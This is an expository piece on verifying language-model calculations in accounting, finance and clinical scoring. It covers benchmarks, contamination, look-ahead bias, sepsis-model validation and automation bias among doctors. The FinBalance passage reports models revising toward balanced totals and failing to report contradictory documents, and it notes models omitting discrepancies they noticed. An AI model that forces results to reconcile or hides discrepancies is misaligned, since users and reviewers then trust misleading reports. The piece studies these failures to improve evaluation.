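Asking the same model again fails this test because it may repeat the same mistake. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro calculate each of about a thousand medical scores. They hid the existing answers from the model and normally accepted a result only if at least four copies agreed. Doctors then calculated the scores for 50 of the most disputed cases. The accepted result differed from the doctor's in 13 of the 50.

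Because these were the most disputed cases, 13 in 50 overstates the usual error rate. But in each of the 13, most of the copies agreed on an answer that a doctor rejected. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote can't remove a shared misreading, because the copies use the same model and instructions. Another company's model gives a better second opinion, although models trained on similar text may also share some mistakes.

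### One operating margin and five mistakes

Operating margin is operating income divided by revenue. Suppose a company's income statement, in thousands of dollars, contains these lines:

| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 842,600 | 790,400 |
| Cost of sales | 505,560 | 466,336 |
| Operating expenses | 235,928 | 213,408 |
| Operating income | 101,112 | 110,656 |

The operating margin for 2025 is 101,112 ÷ 842,600 = 12.0%, down from 14.0% in 2024. A model asked for the 2025 margin uses 2025 revenue but 2024 operating income, and correctly calculates 110,656 ÷ 842,600 = 13.1%. A calculator confirms the division, and a text search finds both numbers in the filing. But an investor who relies on the result will think the margin fell by 0.9 percentage points when it fell by 2.0.

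Other mistakes with the same statement need other checks:

| Fault | What the model reports | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong period | 110,656 ÷ 842,600 = 13.1% | Read each input again under its column heading |
| Wrong unit | Operating income of $101,112 | Read the note at the top of the statement |
| Wrong formula | 337,040 ÷ 842,600 = 40.0%, which is the gross margin | Write down the definition before seeing the model's working |
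| Arithmetic | 101,112 ÷ 842,600 = 12.8% | Repeat the division on a calculator |
| Rounding | $0.1 billion ÷ $0.8 billion = 12.5% | Keep all the digits and round once, at the end |

Ratios can hide unit errors. If the model reads both figures as dollars rather than thousands of dollars, it understates each by a factor of 1,000, but the margin still comes out at 12.0%. A checker who recomputes only the margin will miss the error.

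### Accounting identities and reconciliation

Some checks need no outside source because the figures in a set of accounts must be consistent with one another. Operating income must equal revenue minus costs, and 842,600 − 505,560 − 235,928 = 101,112, so the model's figure of 110,656 is wrong. If the model had taken every figure from the 2024 column, however, the subtraction would have worked and the answer would have been 14.0%, and a reader could catch that mistake only by checking the column heading.

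The best-known accounting identity is that a company's assets equal its liabilities plus its owners' equity. Suppose the company pays $9,000 to repair a van and a model records the payment as a purchase of equipment. Cash falls by $9,000 and equipment rises by $9,000, so the books balance. The payment should have been recorded as an expense, which lowers both assets and equity. Profit before tax is therefore $9,000 too high, but checking the identity doesn't reveal the error because both sides are too high by the same amount.

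Checking that a company's segment figures add up to the reported total will reveal a missing segment, but not two segments whose figures the model has swapped. A mismatch isn't always an error, since many companies report head-office costs and sales between segments on separate lines.

Reconciliation compares two records that different people or organizations made, such as a company's ledger and its bank statement. It is a stronger test than an identity, but the bank statement would only confirm that $9,000 left the account. Someone has to read the invoice to find out that the money paid for a repair.

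*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on accounting. Each model received the invoices, bank statements and contracts of an invented business and had to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and produce a balance sheet. A fixed program then replayed the entries to calculate the balance sheet they implied. The best model reported an exactly correct balance sheet in 46% of cases.

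Several models recorded the transactions much more accurately than they added them up. DeepSeek Chat's own balance sheet was right in only 6.7% of cases, but replaying its entries would have produced the right one in 47.3%. Replaying can't correct a wrong citation, because the program calculates the same totals whichever invoice an entry cites. On a smaller set of cases, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents, and stronger instructions about citations hardly changed this.

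Tumpati and colleagues also showed models the differences between their reported and replayed totals and let them revise once. The share of exact balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points across three model families. But smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at reporting that the documents contradicted one another. The feedback may have steered them toward making the totals agree, when the correct response to contradictory documents was to produce no balance sheet. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes how even a model that notices a discrepancy may leave it out of the final entry.

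### Having a computer run the calculation

A language model that does arithmetic in its reply predicts the digits of the result as it predicts words. It can instead write a short program for a computer to run. For the margin above, the program might be:

```
revenue = 842600
operating_income = 110656
print(operating_income / revenue)
```

The computer prints 0.1313 and many more correct digits, but it cannot detect that the second number belongs to 2024. The program still makes checking easier, because the inputs and the formula are on separate lines and a reviewer can compare each with the filing.

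Models can solve many more financial problems by writing programs than by reasoning in text. *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E et al., 2025) tested models on 238 hard problems. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 65.6% of them by reasoning in text and 83.6% by writing programs. DeepSeek-R1, which already reasoned at length before answering, gained only about two percentage points.

Tang and colleagues then examined 80 problems of all difficulty levels that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong even when it used code. It had misunderstood the question in 20, used a wrong formula in 21 and extracted a wrong input in 7. They classed the other 32 as calculation errors, a category that includes mistakes in rounding, unit conversion, percentage format and sign. Running code doesn't prevent these mistakes when they are written into the code itself.

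Researchers disagree about how many of models' errors come from arithmetic. *FinMMDocR* (2025) attributes only 5 of 100 errors to it and finds that models most often misread the document. In *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), which asks about credit-card agreements, 35 of 50 errors came from a wrong formula or contract rule. By contrast, *QuantEval* (2026) reports that models often found the relevant formula but then made mistakes in arithmetic or units. Even GPT-5 scored below 60% on its reasoning questions.

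*CIFQA* (2026) goes further and calls "arithmetic hallucination" the dominant error in financial questions. But it counts choosing the wrong interest rate as an arithmetic error, which a calculator can't correct. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what to call an arithmetic error. Actual arithmetic mistakes are the easiest to fix, because a computer can do all of the arithmetic.

### Scores on financial tests

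In 2023, finding the right input was the main obstacle. *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues) tested several models on 150 questions about company filings. GPT-4-Turbo answered 19% correctly when it had to search a shared store of all the filings, 79% when the relevant filing was in its prompt, and still only 85% when it was given the right page.

Later tests had models find the filings themselves. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) contains 537 questions that financial professionals wrote and peer-reviewed. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.3% on it, according to The Decoder. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score on Vals AI's revised version, *Finance Agent v1.1*, at 64.4%.

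Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, a harder successor, gave the models a calculator, and most of the leading ones used it more than any other tool. The best score in June 2026 was still only 57.9%, by Gemini 3.5 Flash, even with partial credit for incomplete answers. No model got more than 46% of the questions entirely right. The best scores for building financial models and for comparing past acquisitions were both 23%.

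In one published example, the question was whether the health insurer Centene had owed its customers a rebate for spending too little of their premiums on medical care. The response correctly divided medical costs by premium revenue for both years, giving 86.2% for 2020 and 91.9% for 2025. It lost marks for answering that Centene owed rebates on some local plans but not as a whole company, when the answer in the marking scheme was simply no. That scheme is debatable, since insurers calculate these rebates separately for each state and type of plan, and recomputing the figures could not have settled whether the question was about the whole company or its individual plans.

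Correct formulas don't guarantee correct figures, and the clearest evidence comes from Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark*. Its tasks ask for complete spreadsheet models, such as a company valuation, that would take an expert at least five hours, and Excel does the arithmetic. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 76.7% overall. On tasks that started from an empty workbook, it passed 89% of the formula checks but only 64% of the numerical checks. A formula passes if it refers to the right cells, but its result is still wrong if one of those cells holds a wrong value.

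Several failed numerical checks may come from a single mistake, because one wrong input can make every figure that depends on it wrong. If a valuation has 20 linked steps and each is right 98% of the time, independently, the final figure is right only about 67% of the time. A reviewer with limited time should therefore check the earliest inputs first.

### A kidney-function calculation

Doctors use creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, to adjust the doses of many drugs. The Cockcroft–Gault formula for men is

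clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

and for women the result is multiplied by 0.85. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, give the case of an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg, is 163 cm tall and has a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL:

(140 − 87) × 48 ÷ (72 × 1.4) = 2,544 ÷ 100.8 = 25.2 mL/min

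Many drug labels call for a lower dose below 30 mL/min, so this patient may need one. If a model used the ideal weight for his height, 59.6 kg, it would get 31.3 mL/min, and he might receive the full dose. If it entered his weight in pounds, it would get 55.6, which is plausible for a healthier patient. If it entered his creatinine in the unit European laboratories use, about 124 µmol/L, it would get 0.3, which any doctor would notice. A check for impossible values catches only the last error. To catch the other two, someone must read the weight and its unit in the record and know which weight the formula needs.

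Choosing the formula can also take judgement. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) uses a language model to grade each step of a medical calculation, and instructs it to reject the Cockcroft–Gault equation in favor of CKD-EPI for acute kidney injury. The example is odd because both equations assume a stable creatinine level, and in acute kidney injury the level is changing.

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test of medical calculations, which covers 55 medical calculators. GPT-4 got about half of the cases right. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) found in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* that much of the difficulty was remembering the formula. When he put the formula in the prompt, GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, improved from 51.9% to 81.5%.

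Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 look up the rules of each calculator and write a program for it once. A small model then extracted the values from each patient's notes, and the program did the calculation. This system got 86.7% of 1,100 cases right on a corrected version of the test, compared with 69.5% when the small model answered directly. Of the 146 errors, 80 involved wrong inputs. In the other 66, the inputs were right but the program, or the way it presented the result, was wrong.

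A program for converting steroid doses checked the drug's name for "cortisone" before checking for "hydrocortisone". Since the longer word contains the shorter one, it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone, a weaker drug, and converted 162.935 mg to 4.89 mg of dexamethasone. The usual equivalence, 20 mg of hydrocortisone to 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, gives 6.11 mg. The program had passed its tests on eight randomly chosen examples. Like any symbolic system with a false rule, it would repeat the error for every patient on that drug, so its tests should include each drug in its table.

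### Errors in the answer keys

MedCalc-Bench's own answer for that steroid dose is 6.029 mg. The difference from 6.11 mg seems to come from rounding the conversion factor from 0.0375 to 0.037 before multiplying (162.935 × 0.037 = 6.029). It is within the test's 5% tolerance, but Krohn-Grimberghe lists early rounding in steroid conversion among more than 20 errors he found in the benchmark's calculators. A more serious error was a misspelled name in the code, which removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it.

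Some of the answers depend on a clinical assumption. For a 47-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure, Zhong and colleagues mark their model wrong for not inferring high cholesterol from a prescription for atorvastatin. But doctors commonly prescribe such drugs to people with diabetes whatever their cholesterol level, so a careful doctor might not have inferred it either.

The original benchmark relied on GPT-4 to extract the values used to calculate its answers, and Ye and colleagues recomputed those answers to find out how many were wrong. Their accepted results implied that at least 27% of the test answers were wrong or couldn't be calculated from the notes. In one case GPT-4 had apparently confused hemoglobin with albumin. In the 50 disputed cases that doctors worked out, the original answer matched the doctor's only 10 times.

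Four leading models from early 2026 scored 16 to 23 points higher against the recomputed answers than against the originals. Part of that rise could come from mistakes the models share with Gemini, which produced most of the new answers, but the doctors' results suggest that most of it is real.

Financial tests have the same problem on a smaller scale. Tang and colleagues reviewed 1,330 questions from four existing datasets, corrected the answers to 95, and reworded another 113 that were ambiguous or unsolvable.

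A test's tolerance also affects what its score means for patients. With a margin of 5%, a clearance of 30.5 mL/min counts as correct when the true value is 29.5, although the two can lead to different doses. A pharmacist who recomputes a clearance near a threshold should therefore compare the resulting doses as well as the two clearances.

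## Testing a system on cases it has not seen

A held-out test estimates a system's error rate using cases that weren't used to build or tune it. A hospital needs this rate to decide whether to let a system suggest doses for thousands of patients, because a pharmacist who recomputes one patient's creatinine clearance learns only whether that figure is right. The test can't identify which future answers will be wrong. Even a system that is right 99% of the time gives a wrong answer for about one patient in a hundred, so important answers still need to be checked.

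### How cases leak between sets

Developers divide their cases into three sets. They use training cases to adjust the model's weights and tuning cases to choose between versions, such as two prompts or two search settings. They then measure the chosen version on the test cases, ideally only once. A hospital that buys a finished model never changes the weights, but it is still tuning whenever it rewrites a prompt to fix errors it has seen.

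Suppose the hospital tries 20 prompts on the same 100 cases and reports the best score. If every prompt has a true accuracy of 80% and the scores vary independently, the best score will average about 87%. The extra seven points are luck and would disappear on new cases. In practice the gain would be smaller, because different prompts tend to fail on the same cases, but the hospital needs new cases to measure it.

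Cases can also leak by accident. A patient with six admissions may end up in both the tuning set and the test set, and two contracts that a law firm wrote from one template may be split between them. Splitting the cases by patient or by template prevents this. Financial data need a split by date, since a random split can train a system on Monday's and Wednesday's prices and test it on Tuesday's. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading systems, warns that a model can look strong on a random split and do much worse on a chronological one.

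### How many cases a test needs

If a system errs on a share p of cases and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A hospital that finds no errors in 300 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. In general, the bound is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

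To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the hospital needs about 3,000 clean cases. The bound rises quickly once reviewers find errors:

| Errors found | Upper bound with 300 cases | Upper bound with 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 0.56% |

Three errors in 300 cases is an observed rate of 1%, but the true rate could easily be 2%. The hospital would need about 775 cases with only three errors to show that the rate is below 1%.

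These figures assume that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, finding no errors in 300 cases gives an upper bound of 2% on the error rate. The cases must also be independent. Suppose a law firm asks 30 questions about each of ten contracts, and the system's mistakes come from misreading a whole contract. The firm then has ten independent cases rather than 300, and if it finds no errors, it can conclude only that the system misreads at most 26% of contracts.

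### Rare errors and severe ones

An overall error rate can hide a dangerous failure in an unusual situation. Suppose one patient in 200 takes a certain drug, and the system gives the wrong advice for half of these patients. A random sample of 300 patients has a 47% chance of containing no errors. A hospital testing the system should therefore also collect cases of patients who take the drug. If the system makes no mistakes on 300 of them, its error rate for those patients is at most about 1%. These cases need a separate score, because adding them to the random sample would distort the overall rate.

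Reviewers also need to grade severity. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya that used a language model in 2024. They found hallucinations in 50 records, or 3.4% (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 4.5%), but actively harmful recommendations in 115. Counting only hallucinations would therefore have missed at least 65 of the records with harmful recommendations. The physicians also judged that the management guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of records, so that measure would have been even more misleading.

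### Contamination

Language models train on much of the public web, which includes exam questions, published case reports and the results of past court cases. If a test case or its answer was in that text, the model may recall the answer, and the score will overstate how well it handles new cases. Users usually can't search the training data, so they have to detect this contamination from the model's behavior.

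One method is to ask the model for something it could know only from memory. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) gave GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, only the name of an economic series and a date, and asked for the figure. For US unemployment, its answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for dates before the cutoff and 0.26 points for dates after it. Unemployment changes slowly, so a guess can come close, but an average error of 0.03 points over more than 30 years is hard to explain without memorization.

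Another method is to change a detail in a question so that the answer changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on questions that are easy for people. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model ignored the altered detail and solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. If a model gives the textbook answer to an altered riddle, it has probably learned the original riddle.

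Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data, often using the probabilities the model assigns to the text. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) applies this method to financial forecasts and, as its subtitle indicates, finds limits to what the method can detect.

All these methods can miss contamination. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model may fail to recall an answer under one prompt but recall it under another, so failing to recall it is weak evidence that the model has not seen it. Testing on cases that were never public is safer. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private. Hospitals and law firms have an advantage because their own files are mostly unpublished and resemble their future work.

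### When a forecast is a memory

Contamination is especially hard to avoid in finance, where analysts test trading strategies on past data, a procedure called backtesting. If a model's training data covers the test period, it may include the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Researchers call this look-ahead bias.

Kodak is an extreme example. On July 28, 2020, the company announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, ticker symbol and the date of the rise, and asked whether the price went up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If a backtest had also included the news of the loan, a correct forecast would not have shown that the model could predict the price from the news, because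 it could answer correctly without it.

They turned this query into a general test. For each company and date, they added the probabilities of "up" and "down", leaving out "unknown". The model's reading of news headlines predicted share prices better where this total was high. When the total was one standard deviation higher, the headline signal's effect on the next day's return was about a third larger. This extra effect was no longer statistically significant in 2024, after the model's training data ended, although one year of data is too little to rule out a small one.

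More recent models also recall market movements. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without showing it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, and the confidence interval included zero.

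Errors in the timing of test data can also give a system information from the future. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When he matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 32 basis points (0.32%) per trade. But 178 of the headlines came out after the market had closed, so for those the rule traded at prices set before the news. When he used the actual publication times and traded at the next opening, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The same error would have inflated the results of any trading program, with or without a language model.

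### Remedies and their limits

Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date, the simplest remedy, doesn't work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for quarters between then and its real cutoff. After its real cutoff it was right only 40% of the time, though that period contained only about five quarters. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested the same remedy on nine models and 470 forecasting questions and also found that it fails.

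Asking the model what it knows is no better. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on past share prices, economic figures and interest-rate decisions, leaving out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. GPT-5 chose the correct answer for 76% of the remaining facts, where guessing would give about 27%, but claimed to know only 38%. When the prompt told it to answer as of a past date, the share of outcomes it claimed to know fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed. The claims alone would wrongly suggest that the instruction had stopped the model from using its knowledge of later events.

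Masking removes names and dates from the text, which makes recall harder, but a model can often work out what is missing. Lopez-Lira and colleagues replaced the names, numbers, places and dates in an earnings call, and GPT-4o still identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year. It also recognized every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Smaller companies should be harder to identify. Names don't always help a model, however. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment in which masked headlines produced better returns than the originals within the training period, perhaps because the model's associations with a company interfered with its reading of the news.

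A test on events after the training cutoff avoids the problem, provided the model can't search the web for the outcome. But such periods are short, and *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) describes them as too limited for statistically reliable conclusions. It proposes instead to estimate what the model recalls and subtract the influence of that recall from each answer. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, this correction cut the inflated returns by up to 67%. That figure doesn't show whether any inflation was left, because the remaining return could be genuine.

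The cutoff can also be uncertain. Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but Qian and colleagues found that its accuracy fell to chance for dates after mid-2021, while its responses continued to indicate knowledge of dates up to early 2023. In Gao and colleagues' test, the same model kept giving a definite answer of "up" or "down" for dates up to the stated cutoff. The two studies used different questions, but the comparison suggests that a model can keep answering questions about periods for which its accuracy is no better than chance.

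The most thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before the test period. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, on web pages collected up to that year. They used each model to judge the following year's headlines and simulated trading on those judgments. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 3.20. It rose to 3.65 when the 2024 model judged the headlines from all the years. The difference directly estimates the bias, but only for very small models. The 2024 model scored 23.7% on a general knowledge exam with four choices per question, which is no better than guessing. The results may not carry over to the large models that investors use.

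The bias is large enough to change conclusions about whether these systems have skill. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites a study in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% after the training cutoff. Wang ran six models through 91 simulated trading periods, showing them each headline only after it was published. None earned a significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and common investment styles explained.

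Some financial tasks don't have this problem. A model that copies the reported revenue from a 2007 filing should give the same answer whatever happened in 2008. A model that lists the filing's most important risks may be influenced by what it knows about the financial crisis. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether a human analyst's answer would change if she knew what happened next. If it would, the test must use events from after the model's training cutoff.

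### Epic's sepsis model outside its developer's tests

In medicine, external validation means testing a system at a hospital that played no part in developing it. A well-known example involves a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software company Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It was a statistical formula rather than a language model, but hospitals that buy language models also need to know whether a system developed elsewhere works on their own patients.

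Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. It also raised alerts in 6,971 stays, only about one in eight of which involved sepsis.

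Part of the gap came from different definitions. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by detecting their suspicion, which is of little use as a warning. Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

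In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. It did better than the old version at every site. These figures exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases in which the patient met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available.

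The sites also needed different alert thresholds, which matters to any hospital installing the model. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had copied Emory's threshold. Even with thresholds set for each site, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

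### Silent trials and language models in clinics

In a silent trial, a system runs on live cases, but the staff treating the patients don't see its output. Researchers later compare the output with what happened. *AI as an intervention* recommends such trials for measuring a model under real conditions without affecting care. Wong and colleagues' comparison was partly a silent trial, because the hospitals kept computing the old model's scores in the background after they switched the alerts to the new one.

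A silent trial can expose problems that a test on old records would miss. In a live case, a laboratory result may be missing or a note half finished, whereas a complete record may include a later note that names the diagnosis. Hiding the output from doctors also makes scoring fairer, because a doctor who sees a correct warning may prevent sepsis by treating the patient early, which makes the warning look like a false alarm.

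Tests of language models often use only past cases. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a model's choices with doctors' for 493 past hospital admissions. The model's choices agreed more closely than the doctors' did with prescribing rules that the researchers had fixed in advance. The researchers did not measure patient outcomes, and they recommend a silent trial on live cases as the next step. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* comes closer to live use. It gave two small models the details of new cancer patients before the doctors met to discuss them, so the models could not have drawn on the doctors' decisions.

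A silent trial still can't show whether patients benefit, because nobody acts on the output. Measuring benefit requires a randomized trial, such as the one in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan facilities in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a language model and 2.0% of the other patients. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no safety problem, and any benefit was probably modest.

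### Why one try per question misleads

Most tests use each question only once, although a language model may answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. Suppose two systems each score 90% on 100 questions. The first always fails the same ten questions, while the second has a 10% chance of failing any question on each try, so it answers only about 66% of the questions correctly four times in a row. A single run gives them the same score, even though staff could learn to avoid the weak spots of the first system but not the second.

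Kelly and colleagues measured this with 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as counting objects in similar pictures. They asked each question six times and calculated the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, would all be right. A model that answers correctly five times out of six has a single-try score of 83%. Its consistency score is only 33%, because just five of the 15 ways to pick four of its six answers leave out the wrong one.

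The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. When all 16 answers in a group had to be right (four for each of its four questions), they averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would get all 16 right about 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors clustered on certain questions. Across all 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

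These percentages don't apply directly to medical or legal work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. The models also had no tools. But the gap between a single try and repeated tries probably exists in other work too. In Wang's trading simulations, two runs of the same model, differing only in the random draw, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026. A ranking based on one run per model could easily have put the wrong model first.

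A hospital can run each test case several times and report both the average accuracy and the share of cases the system got right every time. Running 100 cases six times gives a better estimate of accuracy on those cases, but the bound on the error rate for new cases still depends on a sample size of 100, not 600.

### When to test again

A test result applies to one combination of model, settings, prompt, documents and users. When any of these changes, the old error rate may no longer hold.

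The model can change without the customer doing anything. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their test, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. An upgrade needs a test too, because newer versions are often better but not always. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74% for consistency, compared with 50% for Fable 5.1, but Claude Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers than Mythos 5 when it had no sources to consult. A change of settings can matter as much as a new version. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 68% for consistency at its highest level of reasoning effort and 35% at a low level, which a company might well choose to save money.

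A new prompt can fix some errors and cause others. So can new documents in a product that uses retrieval, because an added guideline may push the right passage out of the search results. A system also needs another test when it is used on a new group of patients, even if the software is identical. Epic's original sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital that opens a cancer ward should not rely on test results from before the ward opened.

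Reviewers can repeat a test without judging every case again. If the old and new versions give equivalent answers on 960 of 1,000 cases, reviewers can compare the versions by judging the other 40. But each time staff use the results to improve the prompt, they tune it to those cases, and the scores will gradually overstate how well the system handles new ones. The hospital therefore needs a steady supply of new cases, which it can draw at random from the previous month's work.

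## Human review and the duties of doctors, lawyers and financial firms

Citation checks, recomputation and held-out tests all miss some errors. Hospitals, courts and banks rely on competent professionals to catch the rest. Researchers have tested how well this works by giving professionals AI output containing known mistakes.

The main threat to human review is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people with this bias also discount information that contradicts the machine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A doctor makes an error of commission if she prescribes the wrong drug because the AI suggested it, and an error of omission if she overlooks a drug interaction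 because the AI didn't flag it.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Half received correct recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. About 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

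The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. It also can't show how much the 20-hour course helped, because everyone took it, but the course clearly did not make the doctors immune.

Reviewing a finished draft may be even harder. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one doctor addressed all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

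A doctor who agrees with an AI's wrong suggestion may have reached the same diagnosis independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 simulated consultations conducted by 13 Spanish family doctors. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see the suggestions in only some. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. The effect of the advice is therefore at most the 17-point difference, which was not statistically significant. The 38.8% rate suggests that the same cases mislead doctors and models.

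### Experience, effort and warnings

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Junior residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and in 45.3% when it was wrong. Senior residents did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively.

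Experience protected radiologists much less in an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%, and of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%. The AI's error rate may explain the difference. Half of the estimates in the 2026 study were wrong, some by a lot, so an experienced resident could quickly learn to distrust them. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and only 12 of the next 40 wrong. Commercial systems are usually right much more often, which may make their errors harder to catch.

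The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction required extra effort or when they had a favorable view of AI. Explaining the AI's advice doesn't reliably help. In a randomized study of 457 clinicians, cited in *From model failure to system harm*, biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing the clinicians which parts of the image the AI had relied on did not significantly reduce that loss.

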